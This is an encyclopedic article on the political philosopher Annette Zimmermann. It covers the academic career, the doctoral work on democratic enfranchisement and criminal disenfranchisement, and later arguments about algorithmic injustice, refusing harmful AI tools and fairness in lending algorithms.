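# Annette Zimmermann: career and work in the political philosophy of AI

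## Education, posts and fellowships

Annette Zimmermann is a political philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on democracy, justice and artificial intelligence. Zimmermann began by studying who should have a say in a political decision, the subject of the doctoral thesis, and now works mostly on who should make decisions about AI. These decisions are chiefly about deployment, which means putting an AI system to use in a real setting rather than designing or training it.

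Zimmermann treats decisions about AI as a case of an older democratic problem. In autumn 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they told Wisconsin's L&S Magazine, for its article *Just One Byte*, that a democratic problem arises when a very small group can release powerful tools on its own authority, because citizens and governments then "have to catch up". They had already discussed both democracy and AI during their Princeton years, in the *APA Member Interview* on the blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA). Asked for a favourite among their own writings, they chose a paper on criminal disenfranchisement, the practice of taking away the right to vote, or to hold or seek office, from people guilty of crimes. They also said they were working on the question of who should get to decide "if, when, and where" machine learning enters collective decisions.

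| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | BA | Free University of Berlin |
| Before 2018 | MPhil | University of Oxford |
| 2018 | DPhil (Oxford's name for the PhD) | University of Oxford |
| 2018–20 | Postdoctoral research associate | Princeton University |
| 2020–22 | Lecturer in philosophy | University of York |
| 2020–23 | Technology and Human Rights Fellow | Carr Center, Harvard University |
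| Probably 2022 to the present | Assistant professor of philosophy; also affiliate professor of statistics | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Academic year 2025–26 | Interim chair in political philosophy | University of Bayreuth |
| 15 October 2025 to 15 June 2026 | Guest researcher | Weizenbaum Institute, Berlin |

### Oxford and Princeton

Zimmermann took a first degree in Berlin and both graduate degrees at Oxford, as a member of Nuffield College and St Cross College. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also listed visiting positions at the Australian National University, Yale and Sciences Po in Paris in its profile *Annette Zimmermann*. It gave no dates for them, but all three must have begun by the time Zimmermann's Princeton post ended in 2020.

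Zimmermann's post at Princeton was a joint appointment between the University Center for Human Values and the Center for Information Technology Policy. The first brings together people working on ethics and political philosophy, and the second brings together computer scientists and people who study law and public policy. Zimmermann's title, "Postdoctoral Research Associate in Values and Public Policy", could have belonged to a conventional political philosopher. But the affiliation with the technology policy center put Zimmermann, who was trained to argue about rights and legitimacy, in daily reach of people who build and test AI systems.

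The Princeton project, "The Algorithmic Is Political", was about how new technologies spread risk and uncertainty unevenly across a population, and how that affects equality and justice. Algorithmic bias is one source of this unevenness. If a scoring tool makes more mistakes about one group than about others, members of that group bear more of the risk of its use. Opacity is another source, because the people affected by a result are poorly placed to contest it when nobody can reconstruct how the tool produced it.

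In the interview with the Blog of the APA, Zimmermann also described an approach to philosophy that helps explain the choice of subject. On this account, many moral philosophers pass over plain wrongs, such as discrimination or corruption, and look for puzzles instead. Zimmermann enjoys the puzzles too, but thinks it is often worth explaining why an obvious wrong is wrong, and how wrong it is, because the explanation may be less obvious than the verdict. Algorithmic bias is a good example. Hardly anyone defends a racially biased risk score, but a philosopher who stopped there would miss the harder questions of who is responsible for the bias and what a society should do about it.

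### York and Harvard

In 2020 Zimmermann moved to the University of York as a lecturer, a British post roughly equal to an American assistant professorship. The job was permanent, unlike the fixed-term contracts many philosophers hold in the years after a doctorate, such as Zimmermann's at Princeton.

The Harvard fellowship began in the same year and ran alongside the York job, which was possible because the programme did not require fellows to move. According to the Carr-Ryan Center's *Technology and Human Rights Fellowship* (the centre was then called the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy), it brought together between 10 and 15 "virtual fellows" each year under its director, the philosopher Mathias Risse. When the centre announced the first group in 2019, it expected each fellow to carry out research, contribute to monthly colloquiums and take part in the centre's events on technology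 and human rights.

The Harvard fellowship lasted until 2023, so it also overlapped with Zimmermann's job at Wisconsin. Some later biographies place the fellowship before Wisconsin. It did start earlier, but that order wrongly suggests it had ended by then. The UW–Madison Department of Statistics, in its profile *Annette Zimmermann*, described Zimmermann as both a Wisconsin professor and a current Harvard fellow.

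### Wisconsin

Zimmermann's York lectureship ended in 2022, which is by far the most likely year for their move to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, though no source gives an exact day. By the autumn of 2023, *L&S Magazine* described them as an assistant professor of philosophy who had addressed an audience of hundreds in Montreal earlier that year, at the main academic conference on AI, ethics and society. Emily Fletcher, then the new head of the philosophy department, called Zimmermann a recent hire in the department's *Letter from the Chair*. She did not count them among the three philosophers who had arrived that autumn, so they must have started earlier.

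The university hires some of its staff in clusters, appointing people in several departments at once to work on a shared theme. Zimmermann belongs to the cluster in the ethics of computing, data and information, which began with a 2020 round of hiring that brought together researchers from philosophy, the Information School and computer sciences. Clinton Castro, in the Information School, works on fair machine learning and on how phones compete for attention. James Goodrich, a colleague in philosophy, studies the power that companies gain by owning data about their users. In 2023, Zimmermann's research was largely about the scores that courts use to predict reoffending and about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated score too much even when other evidence contradicts it. Zimmermann was also preparing a new undergraduate course, "The Ethics of AI and Machine Learning".

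Zimmermann is also an affiliate professor of statistics, a post that ties a scholar to a second department without changing their main job. Zimmermann has offered, capacity permitting, to mentor undergraduate and graduate statistics students whose research raises ethical questions, and to advise on dissertations of that kind. A student writing a thesis on models that rank loan applicants, for example, could get help with the fairness of the ranking. Zimmermann had technical colleagues at the Princeton research centre too, but the statistics affiliation reaches people who are still learning to build models. The philosophy department has its own affiliates from other departments, including Castro.

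Zimmermann and Goodrich set up a regular workshop in the autumn of 2023 where researchers from across the campus presented unfinished work. They were also developing a research lab on political philosophy, the philosophy of economics, and AI and data. This is presumably the Philosophy of AI & Data Lab, which Zimmermann co-founded, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Annette Zimmermann*.

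In 2024, Zimmermann and four colleagues won seed money from the university for a research group on AI and uncertainty. Zimmermann led it jointly with Devin Kennedy, a historian of computing. The other members were Castro; Jeremy Morris, who studies media industries; and Alan Rubel, a specialist in information ethics and law. As the UW–Madison Institute for Research in the Humanities explains in *AI & Uncertainty Group*, the members chose this theme because uncertainty creates difficulties but can also be useful. AI makes the future harder to foresee, and people disagree deeply about how to regulate it, but admitting how much remains open can weaken the impression that the technology has only one possible course. This fits Zimmermann's wider concerns, since the public can hardly make decisions about a technology whose path is already fixed.

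In the summer of 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funding agency, awarded the group a grant to open the Center for Humanistic Inquiry into AI and Uncertainty. Watters (2025), in *Answering the Tough AI Questions*, put the grant at $500,000 over three years, plus up to $220,000 in federal matching funds, and named Zimmermann as a member of the steering committee. The committee chose the issues the centre would study and its general method, and helped to develop a university certificate in the ethics of data and AI, according to the centre's *Center Leadership*. Morris is the director. The centre planned to open in the spring of 2026 and house up to four Wisconsin academics working on "AI and Knowledge", according to the UW–Madison Department of Philosophy's *Philosophy faculty help set up AI Research Center* (2025).

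Biographies from 2026 still list Zimmermann as leading the Uncertainty and AI group, although the institute that housed the group now describes it in the past tense. Most likely, the centre has absorbed the group and the biographies are out of date.

Zimmermann also sits on the Thought Leaders Committee of RISE-AI, the university's campus-wide programme for research on artificial intelligence. The programme is based in the Data Science Institute, but UW–Madison wants it to include people from law, economics, psychology, philosophy and other fields because AI carries risks as well as benefits for human life. A later *Letter from the Chair* from the UW–Madison Department of Philosophy announced that the university would pay for a RISE post in the department for a philosopher of mind, whose teaching would include AI.

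### Prizes and advisory work

The earliest of Zimmermann's three main awards, in 2020, was the David Roscoe Award, then in its second year, a prize from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics research institute, for essays by early-career writers on how science bears on ethics and society. She won it for "Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice", which she wrote for the *Boston Review* with Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim, both doctoral students at Princeton. According to the Hastings Center's *Award-Winning Essay*, the three shared $2,000 and received the award on 15 October at an online meeting of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities.

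In 2021 Zimmermann won the American Philosophical Association's public philosophy prize for work in the *New Statesman*, a British political magazine, according to UW–Madison's expert profile, *Annette Zimmermann*. The prize rewards writing for general readers. Zimmermann's academic papers have appeared in journals such as *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*.

The third award, the Vilas Early Career Investigator Award, is internal to Wisconsin and recognises research and teaching. The estate of William F. Vilas funds three years of research, in Zimmermann's case from 2023 to 2026. *42 faculty honored with Vilas professorships and awards* (Barncard, 2024) lists Zimmermann among 14 early-career winners. The university published that list in April 2024, so the award can seem to have started a year later than it did.

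Outside the university, Zimmermann has advised public bodies on technology. The Department of Statistics lists UNESCO, the OECD, the UK Parliament, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Australian Human Rights Commissioner, Germany's economics ministry, and its national aerospace centre. The department does not say what the advice was or whether anyone took it.

### Germany, 2025–26, and the position in late 2026

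Zimmermann spent the academic year 2025–26 in Germany, holding two posts at once. The University of Bayreuth's *Welcome Annette Zimmermann!* (2025), a notice of 6 October, introduced them as deputy professor for the chair of political philosophy "this academic year". English-language biographies call this job an interim chair. In Germany, a deputy professor covers a vacant chair while the university looks for a permanent holder. Bayreuth was looking for one, and its *Full Professor (m/f/d) Political Philosophy* advertised a permanent professorship to start on 1 September 2026.

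The other post was at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies how digital technology changes society. Zimmermann was a guest in its research group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics from 15 October 2025 to 15 June 2026, and used the time to complete the book *Democratizing AI*. In May 2026 they spoke in Berlin at re:publica, a large annual conference on digital culture and politics. The conference's speaker page, *Annette Zimmermann*, listed both German posts under that academic year and described Zimmermann as "normally" at Wisconsin.

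The sources conflict on whether Zimmermann still held the interim chair at Bayreuth in late 2026. The Network of European Museum Organisations (NEMO), introducing Zimmermann for a keynote on 12 October 2026, described an assistant professor at Wisconsin who "holds" the Bayreuth chair. According to Bayreuth, the appointment was for the previous academic year, and the date set for a permanent successor had passed. NEMO's *Annette Zimmermann* probably repeats an older biography, though universities sometimes extend an interim post when an appointment runs late. The sources agree about Wisconsin. In August 2026 the UW–Madison Department of Philosophy still listed Zimmermann on its faculty, and the UW–Madison Center for the Humanities' *Annette Zimmermann* gave the title as assistant professor of philosophy. The Wisconsin post is also the best-supported position for late 2026.

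## Early work on who has a right to vote

At Oxford, Zimmermann researched whether there is a better basis than citizenship for deciding who is entitled to take part in a polity's decisions. Political theorists call the question of who is entitled to do so, and why, the democratic boundary problem. A group cannot settle it by voting, because it would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. Most countries go by citizenship, but this raises the same question, since the representatives of existing citizens make the rules on who can become one.

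In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini considers two principles the leading answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone the laws bind. The two often pick out the same people, because a law usually affects those who must obey it, but they pick out different people when a decision made in one country harms people in another.

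Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, take an example from a novel by Neal Stephenson. A billionaire in Texas uses an enormous gun to fire sulphur into the atmosphere and cool the planet, which helps some people and harms others all over the world. Suppose an American legislature had to decide whether to permit this. Under the all-affected principle, a farmer abroad whose rains would fail should have a say, because the farmer has a great deal at stake. But the farmer gets no say under the all-subjected principle, because American law on firing projectiles from Texas does not bind the farmer.

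Zimmermann's doctoral thesis, *Democratic enfranchisement beyond citizenship* (2018), supervised by the political philosopher Cécile Fabre, consists of four papers on the all-affected principle. The thesis defines this principle as the view that everyone whose morally weighty interests a democratic decision affects has a right to take part in that decision. The first paper's title begins with "Narrow Possibilism", which probably refers to a familiar difficulty. Who is affected often depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes. One solution is to include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect, but that might be nearly everybody. A narrow version would presumably count only some of these possibilities.

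### Who counts as affected

In *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected principle* (2017), Zimmermann began by limiting the interests that count. Zimmermann was still a doctoral student when the article came out in September 2018, in an issue dated 2017.

On this version of the principle, two interests, wellbeing and autonomy, are important enough to give a person a right to participate. Wellbeing covers basic needs and the ability to pursue one's own idea of a good life. Autonomy is the ability to make one's own decisions free from coercion and manipulation. Mere preferences are not enough, so someone who dislikes a neighbouring country's choice of anthem has no claim to vote on it.

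Zimmermann argues that a weighty interest entitles a person to a say, not just to the good treatment that a kind dictator could provide. In her view, people without a say lose something even if the decision goes their way. They have no democratic means of making others consider their interests, and the state publicly denies that they are equals. The people who do decide also know less about what is at stake.

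Zimmermann then asks what it means to be affected in the relevant way. Coercion is the clearest case. A state that threatens people with penalties restricts their autonomy, so they should have a say in how it does so. A background threat can be enough, since people who live beside a state that might annex their land will plan their lives around that danger even if the state never acts. Exploitation also counts, although exploiters usually make offers rather than threats. An employer who takes unfair advantage of a worker wrongs that worker even if the job leaves them better off.

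The last case, reciprocity, involves no wrong. Asylum seekers in Britain normally may not take paid work, but many share society's burdens by caring for others or volunteering. Citizens of a country with a trade agreement share benefits and burdens with a society they do not live in. Zimmermann holds that such people need assurance that the terms will stay fair, and that they can have it only if they help decide those terms.

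Because the list includes coercion, this version gives a say to everyone who would have one under the all-subjected principle, and also to people whom the laws do not bind. This breadth is its attraction, but it also invites the most serious objection to the all-affected principle, that almost everyone would get a vote on almost everything. Rich countries' wars, farm subsidies and interest rates, for example, affect people all over the world.

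Some defenders accept much of this. Robert Goodin, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), argues that electorates should reach far beyond national borders. He adds that critics cannot avoid this conclusion by switching to the all-subjected principle. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so their laws already bind many people who have never been there. If most of a state's laws do not affect outsiders, Goodin suggests, outsiders could vote only on the kinds of law that do, much as federations divide authority by subject. Boudou, in *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, is more cautious and rejects both a global electorate and a general extension of the vote. Boudou uses the principle to assess how people on both sides of a border take part in decisions and who represents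 them.

Zimmermann replies that the principle gives people a right to take part in particular decisions, or sets of decisions, and never a general right to vote on whatever a state does. This answers the objection that people would have a say in "everything" better than the objection that "almost everyone" would have one. Trade agreements link most of the world's countries, so the reciprocity test alone would give hundreds of millions of people some say in American or European trade policy. Someone would also have to judge, before each decision, whose weighty interests it affects, and that power would need a democratic justification too. Still, the reply makes the principle much less sweeping than its critics suggest, especially since a "say" need not mean a vote.

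### Economic participation

The article's main argument starts from this last point. If people have a right to participate because their interests need protection, the right is abstract and can take the form of a vote, a candidacy or a protest march. Supporters of the principle had written mostly about the vote. But exploitation and reciprocity often occur in economic relationships, where a vote may do little for the person affected. Zimmermann concludes that if an economic form of participation protects the same interests better, or alone protects them, supporters of the principle must grant it for the same reason they would grant the vote.

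Economic participation covers two kinds of activity. People can use money or other resources to express any political preference, for example by joining a boycott or donating to a campaign. They can also take part in decisions about how resources are used, for example by striking or helping to set a public budget. Ordinary buying, selling and working for private ends do not count.

Economic participation can sometimes replace political rights. In the late 1980s the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began letting residents meet in neighbourhood assemblies, discuss what the area needed and appoint representatives to allocate public funds. Corruption had long made ordinary political rights a poor means of getting public money spent fairly. The new system, called participatory budgeting, drew in people who had not taken part before, widened access to water and led to more schools. By 2012 some 1,500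 cities had adopted it. Zimmermann sees it as a possible second-best option for foreign residents who cannot vote, and imagines towns on either side of a border running a joint budget for environmental protection.

Zimmermann's own premises raise a difficulty here. One reason for giving affected people a say was to acknowledge them publicly as equals. A foreign resident who may discuss the drains at a budget meeting but not vote for the mayor might get better drains and still feel like a second-class member of the city. Zimmermann can answer that a true substitute for the vote must protect a person's interests equally well, so a budget meeting that leaves people with lower standing does not qualify. Substitutes will then be very rare, which Zimmermann already concedes they may be.

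In other cases, economic participation strengthens political rights. The Latvian building company Laval won a contract to renovate a school in Sweden and paid its Latvian workers much less than local workers would have earned. When it refused to sign a collective agreement, two Swedish unions took strike action that in effect shut it out of the country. Citizens who want fair wages can vote for a party that promises them, and a strike shows that party and its opponents how many people share their concern.

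It can also limit what a stronger party can do. Viking Line, a Finnish company, tried to register a ship as Estonian so that it could pay the lower Estonian wages. A threatened strike gave the company a reason to negotiate, which the seafarers' objections alone did not. The company went to court instead, and the case reached the European Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour.

The court's rulings in both labour cases drew wide criticism for putting business interests ahead of workers. Zimmermann argues that the strikes still had political effects because the rulings started a public debate about the right to strike across borders. That is true, but public debate alone does not secure workers' wages. The cases show that economic participation can apply pressure that a vote cannot. But it depends on courts and legislatures for protection, so people who have only economic rights are in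 a weak position.

#### Accountability and its duties

Economic participation makes democratic accountability harder. Election results are public, and voters can remove a representative who harms them. The political effect of a boycott or a donation is much harder to trace, because private transactions receive less scrutiny and may fall under the conflicting laws of several countries. It is often unclear who should answer for the damage, and to whom. If economic rights let some people harm the weighty interests of others unnoticed, those rights defeat their purpose under the principle.

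Zimmermann therefore attaches two duties to these rights. People must be able to justify publicly how they use them. They need not explain every purchase to everyone it affects, but they must have a justification if an affected person challenges them. The duty also covers a failure to act. A worker who refuses to join a strike weakens the strikers' bargaining position and may set a bad precedent for workers at another company, so the worker owes them an explanation.

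The other duty is not to misuse economic rights intentionally and foreseeably in an unjust or exploitative way. Zimmermann contrasts the international boycott of South African goods under apartheid with a boycott of a company because LGBTQ people run it. Both use private spending for a political end, but the first aimed to end an injustice, while the second would deepen one by punishing people for a morally arbitrary characteristic.

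Zimmermann argues that the duty protects only the weighty interests in autonomy and wellbeing, and that a boycott or strike may override even these when it protects such interests better overall. This answers a possible objection that the duty asks too much, since almost any effective strike or boycott hurts somebody.

Unequal wealth is a harder problem. Each voter has one vote, but a billionaire can donate or withhold far more money than a cleaner can. Zimmermann quotes the philosopher Thomas Christiano's warning that the ordinary use of property can undermine political equality. Yet rich donors who give openly, in good faith and for a defensible cause breach neither duty, however much influence they gain. Zimmermann allows that justice can override a right to fund campaigns when foreigners' donations would interfere disproportionately in a country's politics. The same reasoning seems to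 justify limits on donations by rich citizens. These limits would have to come from law, because a duty to give reasons does not reduce a donor's power.

### Political wrongdoing and the loss of the vote

The boundary problem also arises when states deny the vote to people they already govern. Many states take away prisoners' right to vote, though few people are more subject to a state's laws or more affected by its decisions. In November 2016, about 6.1 million Americans could not vote because of a conviction, and many of them had already left prison. In *Criminal Disenfranchisement and the Concept of Political Wrongdoing*, Zimmermann (2019) argues that such policies exclude the wrong people.

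The article starts from a presumption in favour of universal suffrage. People use their political rights to defend their other rights, including the right to challenge how the state punishes. Removing political rights therefore requires an especially strong justification. The same standard applies to partial losses, such as banning someone who can still vote from donating to campaigns.

Zimmermann mainly argues against positive retributivism, the theory that it is enough to justify punishing the guilty that they deserve it. Some positive retributivists argue that people who break democratically made laws show disregard for those laws, so it is fitting to suspend them from helping to make new ones. Zimmermann thinks a conviction for a serious crime is a poor sign of the attitude that supposedly makes someone unfit to vote. A murderer may respect every law except the one against murder, and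 someone with no criminal record may have contempt for democracy.

Zimmermann defends negative retributivism instead. On this view, the state may punish people only if they deserve it and the punishment also does some good. This raises the questions of who deserves disenfranchisement in particular and what it achieves.

Zimmermann's answer to the first question is people guilty of "political wrongdoing", which she explains with a series of cases about a woman named Jane. When Jane murders Gary out of hatred, she wrongs the public, but the act is wrong mainly because of what it does to Gary. When she bribes the prosecutor to lie in court, this is wrong mainly because it corrupts an institution everyone relies on. If she has a rival candidate for mayor killed, the murder becomes a political wrong because she does it to bypass a fair election.

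A crime counts as political wrongdoing if it is wrong mainly because it wrongs the public, and if it meets two further conditions:

- it wrongfully creates a serious risk of harm to democratic institutions or procedures, even if the harm never occurs;
- the wrongdoer has a wrongful intention that makes a difference to whether the harm could occur.

Election rigging, large-scale corruption, treason and serious abuse of office qualify. One person voting under someone else's name usually does not, because the act is too small to threaten the system. Civil disobedience in the cause of justice does not either, because the intention is not wrongful.

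The intention condition can cover a state that never carries out its plan. In one of Zimmermann's cases, a foreign state plans to interfere in an American election, learns that another state is already doing so, and drops its plan because it expects to benefit anyway. Zimmermann counts both states as political wrongdoers, because the one that dropped its plan would have acted if the other had pulled out. This is hard to accept as a basis for punishment, since that state has done nothing and a court would have to convict it on a guess about what it would have done.

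By this definition, existing policies wrongly take the vote from people whose crimes, however grave, had nothing to do with democracy, and let some political wrongdoers keep the rights they abused. An official who rigs elections through access to the voting machines could keep doing so after losing the right to vote. Removing the official from office, and perhaps barring them from the next election, would stop the rigging for as long as the penalty lasted.

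A sceptic may ask why the penalty has to match the crime so closely, since prison takes away liberty and hardly anyone thinks it should be only for kidnappers. Zimmermann replies that the state must justify each part of a punishment separately. Locking up a murderer can prevent further murders, but taking away the murderer's vote prevents nothing, so it is unnecessary. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks punishment must do some good. It will not persuade a committed retributivist, who thinks a grave enough crime can deserve the loss of the vote even if nothing useful follows. Bennett (2014), in *Penal Disenfranchisement*, takes roughly that position and would reserve the penalty for the most serious crimes, whereas Zimmermann would apply it according to the kind of crime. Zimmermann admits that the argument rests partly on an intuition about which penalties fit which crimes, and that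 people who do not share it may reach an impasse.

In practice, a government that controls its prosecutors could charge opposition leaders with corruption or conspiracy with a foreign power, then bar them from office on exactly the grounds that Zimmermann accepts. Zimmermann objects to the deterrence theory of punishment partly because people who have wrongly lost their political rights cannot use them to fight back. A politician convicted on false charges would be in the same position, even though Zimmermann's theory forbids punishing the innocent.

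Zimmermann argues that states may disenfranchise political wrongdoers only under certain conditions. The penalty must be temporary and in proportion to the crime, and it should not depend on luck, as it does when one prisoner's sentence happens to include an election and another's does not. Zimmermann also concludes that if the policy would make racial injustice worse, that is an overriding reason not to adopt it, and the state should disenfranchise nobody. When the article appeared, more than one in five African American citizens in Florida, Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia could not vote because of a conviction. American police and prosecutors treat members of racial minorities more harshly, so even a much narrower policy might fall mainly on them.

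## Algorithmic injustice and the choice not to use AI

Zimmermann's argument about disenfranchisement concluded that a rule defensible in principle is unjust when biased police and prosecutors decide whom it affects. Their work on AI starts from a similar problem. Even if a court or bank applies the same formula to everyone, a formula that software learns from old records can carry past unfairness into new decisions.

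The Princeton project "The Algorithmic Is Political" was about how new technologies spread risk. In the March 2020 interview with the Blog of the APA, Zimmermann asked more specifically what society owes to people harmed by a biased algorithm, what makes a model good enough if every model is wrong in some way, and whether there are decisions that people should not hand over to an algorithm, however accurate it becomes. On the last question, Zimmermann thought that justice may sometimes require fallible people to keep arguing with each other, and much of Zimmermann's later work defends this view.

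A year earlier, on 25 March 2019, the blog Freedom to Tinker published "AI Ethics: Seven Traps", a deliberately exaggerated list of mistakes about ethics that Zimmermann wrote with Bendert Zevenbergen. One mistake is to treat fairness as the whole of ethics, when a fair system may still invade people's privacy. Another is to reduce ethics to a checklist that a developer completes once, even though some problems become apparent only later. Zimmermann and Zevenbergen also reject the idea that ethics is useless unless it produces one right answer. People can often tell that an option is clearly wrong without knowing which option is best, and that is enough to make a case against using a particular tool.

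### Biased data and feedback loops

Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim applied this thinking to policing in "Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice", their prize-winning 2020 essay in *Boston Review*. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send officers. They argue that these records are biased because police have watched Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities too closely. Officers discover more crimes where more of them are present. The software then forecasts more crime in the same places, and the resulting arrests become new data.

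To see how this loop works, suppose two districts each have 50 offences a year. Police detect 60% of them in the first district, which they patrol heavily, and 30% in the second. They therefore record 30 offences in the first and 15 in the second, and the software rates the first district as twice as dangerous, although the two are the same. If the department then divides its patrols two to one, and detection depends on patrols, the detection rates stay at 60% and 30%. Police record 30 and 15 offences again the next year, and the forecast seems to have been right. If the department reacts more strongly and moves patrols until it detects 80% and 10%, it will record 40 offences in the first district and 5 in the second.

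Better accuracy does not solve this problem. In the illustration, the software predicts recorded crime perfectly, so a developer who tests it against the records will find nothing to fix. According to the essay, engineers might repair faults in an algorithm's decision rules, but the system would still learn from data shaped by injustice.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* replies that the objection from biased data is not decisive, because the evidence of racial bias in any particular system is often inconclusive. The illustration assumes 50 offences in each district, but a real police department sees only the records. Records of 30 and 15 would also fit a second district that had 25 offences and the same 60% detection rate as the first. Telling the two situations apart would require a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims. The essay's general point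 about overpolicing does not establish how misleading a particular city's records are, but a department that does not know this has little reason to trust its forecasts.

Data are only part of the problem. Developers also choose what an algorithm should measure, including what counts as "creditworthiness" or a "high-risk individual", and the essay treats these choices as moral as well as technical. Zimmermann later gave a medical example in a Princeton Engineering podcast interview, *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused*. Some diagnostic tools relied on the past cost of patients' care, which put Black patients at a disadvantage because they had received less costly care for serious conditions.

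The essay compares algorithms with medicines, which go through trials before approval and which regulators can recall afterwards. Downes, in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, highlights the essay's claim that holding someone accountable after the harm is not enough. Society as a whole, not only the technology industry, must first be able to ask whether to use AI in a given area at all. Once a system is in place, people tend to debate how to improve it and stop considering whether to do without it. In later work, Zimmermann took up the question of how the public could make such decisions.

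### Tools that should not be built

"Stop Building Bad AI" made the case for refusal in the spring of 2021. It appeared in Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* issue, beside a forum led by the economist Daron Acemoglu. According to the summary in *The algorithmic is political* (Zimmermann and Lord 2024), a published conversation about the essay, it challenges the assumption that everyone will eventually benefit if companies keep deploying and gradually improving AI tools. Zimmermann wants people to ask first what a tool is for.

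On the Princeton Engineering podcast, Zimmermann discussed several tools that fail this test. Some companies sell software that scores a person's beauty by measuring the distances between facial features. One such tool left dark-skinned faces out of its ranking of the most beautiful people. Even if that bias were corrected, it would still be unclear why anyone needs the score. Researchers at Stanford built a tool to predict from a photograph whether someone is gay. Zimmermann objects to this even if the predictions are accurate, because the method recalls the racist pseudoscience of judging character from skulls and faces. Using the tool also sends the public the message that some people just "look gay". Philosophers call this an expressive harm, a wrong that lies in what an act communicates.

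A pointless tool can also lead to a dangerous one. Megvii, the Chinese company behind the beauty-scoring tool Face++, worked with Huawei to test a "Uighur alarm" that would pick out members of a persecuted minority. This is a reason not to build such tools, since a company that builds one but doesn't use it still has the expertise. But people can use the same expertise to unlock phones or find missing children, so on its own the argument would rule out far more than beauty scores. It is strongest when the tool's original purpose has little value.

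Zimmermann's case against facial recognition in policing is different, because catching criminals is a legitimate purpose. She objects that the tools make more mistakes about some groups than others, and that police would use them in an unjust system. San Francisco and Somerville banned police from using the tools, and in 2020 Amazon and IBM announced that they would stop supplying them to police for the time being. Other companies wanted to improve the tools instead. Google hired a contractor to collect more dark-skinned faces, and its workers offered five-dollar gift cards to Black and homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta. Workers later told reporters that they had described the scan to people as a "selfie game" and told them that it was not being recorded. Zimmermann concludes that this attempt to make the technology fairer exploited the people it was supposed to help.

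That episode shows what is wrong with one way of gathering data, and a company could instead ask people openly and pay them properly. The deeper argument is that even a system that recognises every face equally well would help a biased police force do more of what it already does. Here Zimmermann supports only a temporary refusal, until policing improves, but does not say how much it would have to improve, which matters to a city deciding when to lift a ban.

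Refusal also seems futile if a less scrupulous company will build the tool anyway. One response is for a whole profession to refuse together. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes how the American Institute of Architects banned its members in 2020 from designing execution chambers and spaces for prolonged solitary confinement, after a campaign that began in 2003. The campaigners argued that good design matters little if the people inside should not be there. Zimmermann makes a similar argument about the accuracy of AI tools.

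### Treating like cases alike

Many institutions will use algorithms anyway. In *Proceed with Caution* (2022), Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach, a philosopher at Northeastern University, ask what justice then requires of them. They argue that an algorithmic procedure can be unfair even when it applies the same rules to everyone, a possibility that critics often overlook when they complain about unfair results. A fair procedure must treat like cases alike, and an algorithm may be wrong about which cases are alike.

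Its main example is an American mortgage lender whose software accurately predicts who will fail to repay. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple live in a district that banks once refused to serve because of its residents' race, and that still has poor schools and a polluting highway nearby. Another applicant carries the same credit risk but has suffered no such disadvantage. The software recommends treating them all the same. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the cases differ morally, because injustice helps explain the risk in the first two but not in the last.

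Structural injustice is a confounder, a hidden cause of two things that makes one a good predictor of the other. It affects both where people live and whether they can repay loans, so a postcode predicts default. If society became fairer, the postcode would stop being a useful predictor. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) has since made a related question central to algorithmic fairness, namely whether the value of an algorithm's output as evidence depends on structural injustice.

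The simplest remedy, hiding race and gender from the software, fails because other facts, some of them surprising, serve as proxies for them. Districts that lenders once shunned are hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so even a neighbourhood's average temperature reflects past discrimination. Hiding race also makes it harder to find out how much race affects the results.

#### Why formal fairness measures fall short

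Computer scientists know that hiding race does not work, and have proposed many mathematical tests of fairness instead. One requires equal error rates across groups, and another requires a given score to mean the same level of risk in every group. Both tests compare predictions with outcomes, so a lender who could foresee every default would pass them, yet would still turn away the single mother and the couple.

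The test closest to the article's own principle comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. It starts with a measure of how different two applicants are, d(x, y), which runs from 0 to 1. M(x) stands for the chances of each outcome that the system gives applicant x, and D measures how far apart two such sets of chances are. The system is fair if, for every pair of applicants,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

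If two applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points.

The result of the test depends on how someone chooses the distance measure d. If d measures credit risk alone, the single mother and the applicant without her disadvantages are at distance 0, and the lender may not treat her more leniently. If d also reflects injustice, the lender may be more lenient but does not have to be, because the test only limits how differently the system may treat two people. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that choosing d requires moral and political judgement and cannot be reduced to a formula.

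The choice is harder when people face more than one kind of disadvantage. In the article's example, a bank rejects a loan application from Ana, a Black woman. Adding the average disadvantage of Black applicants to that of women may misdescribe her position, because Black women can face problems that neither Black men nor white women do. A developer could treat Black women as a separate group and equalise the results, but the same result can still affect people differently. If the bank also rejects Betty, a white woman in a similar financial position, the rejection may harm Ana more because of the other obstacles she faces.

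#### What human decision-makers must do

The article's positive proposal concerns the people who use the software. They commit "doxastic negligence" if they decide how someone should be treated purely because of an algorithm's output. This is wrong even if they happen to reach the right conclusion. A loan officer who sees "high risk of default" should ask three things:

- whether there are options besides approval and refusal, such as a different interest rate or help from social services;
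- what a refusal would do to this applicant, given their circumstances;
- how far the officer's own biases or lack of information might distort the judgement.

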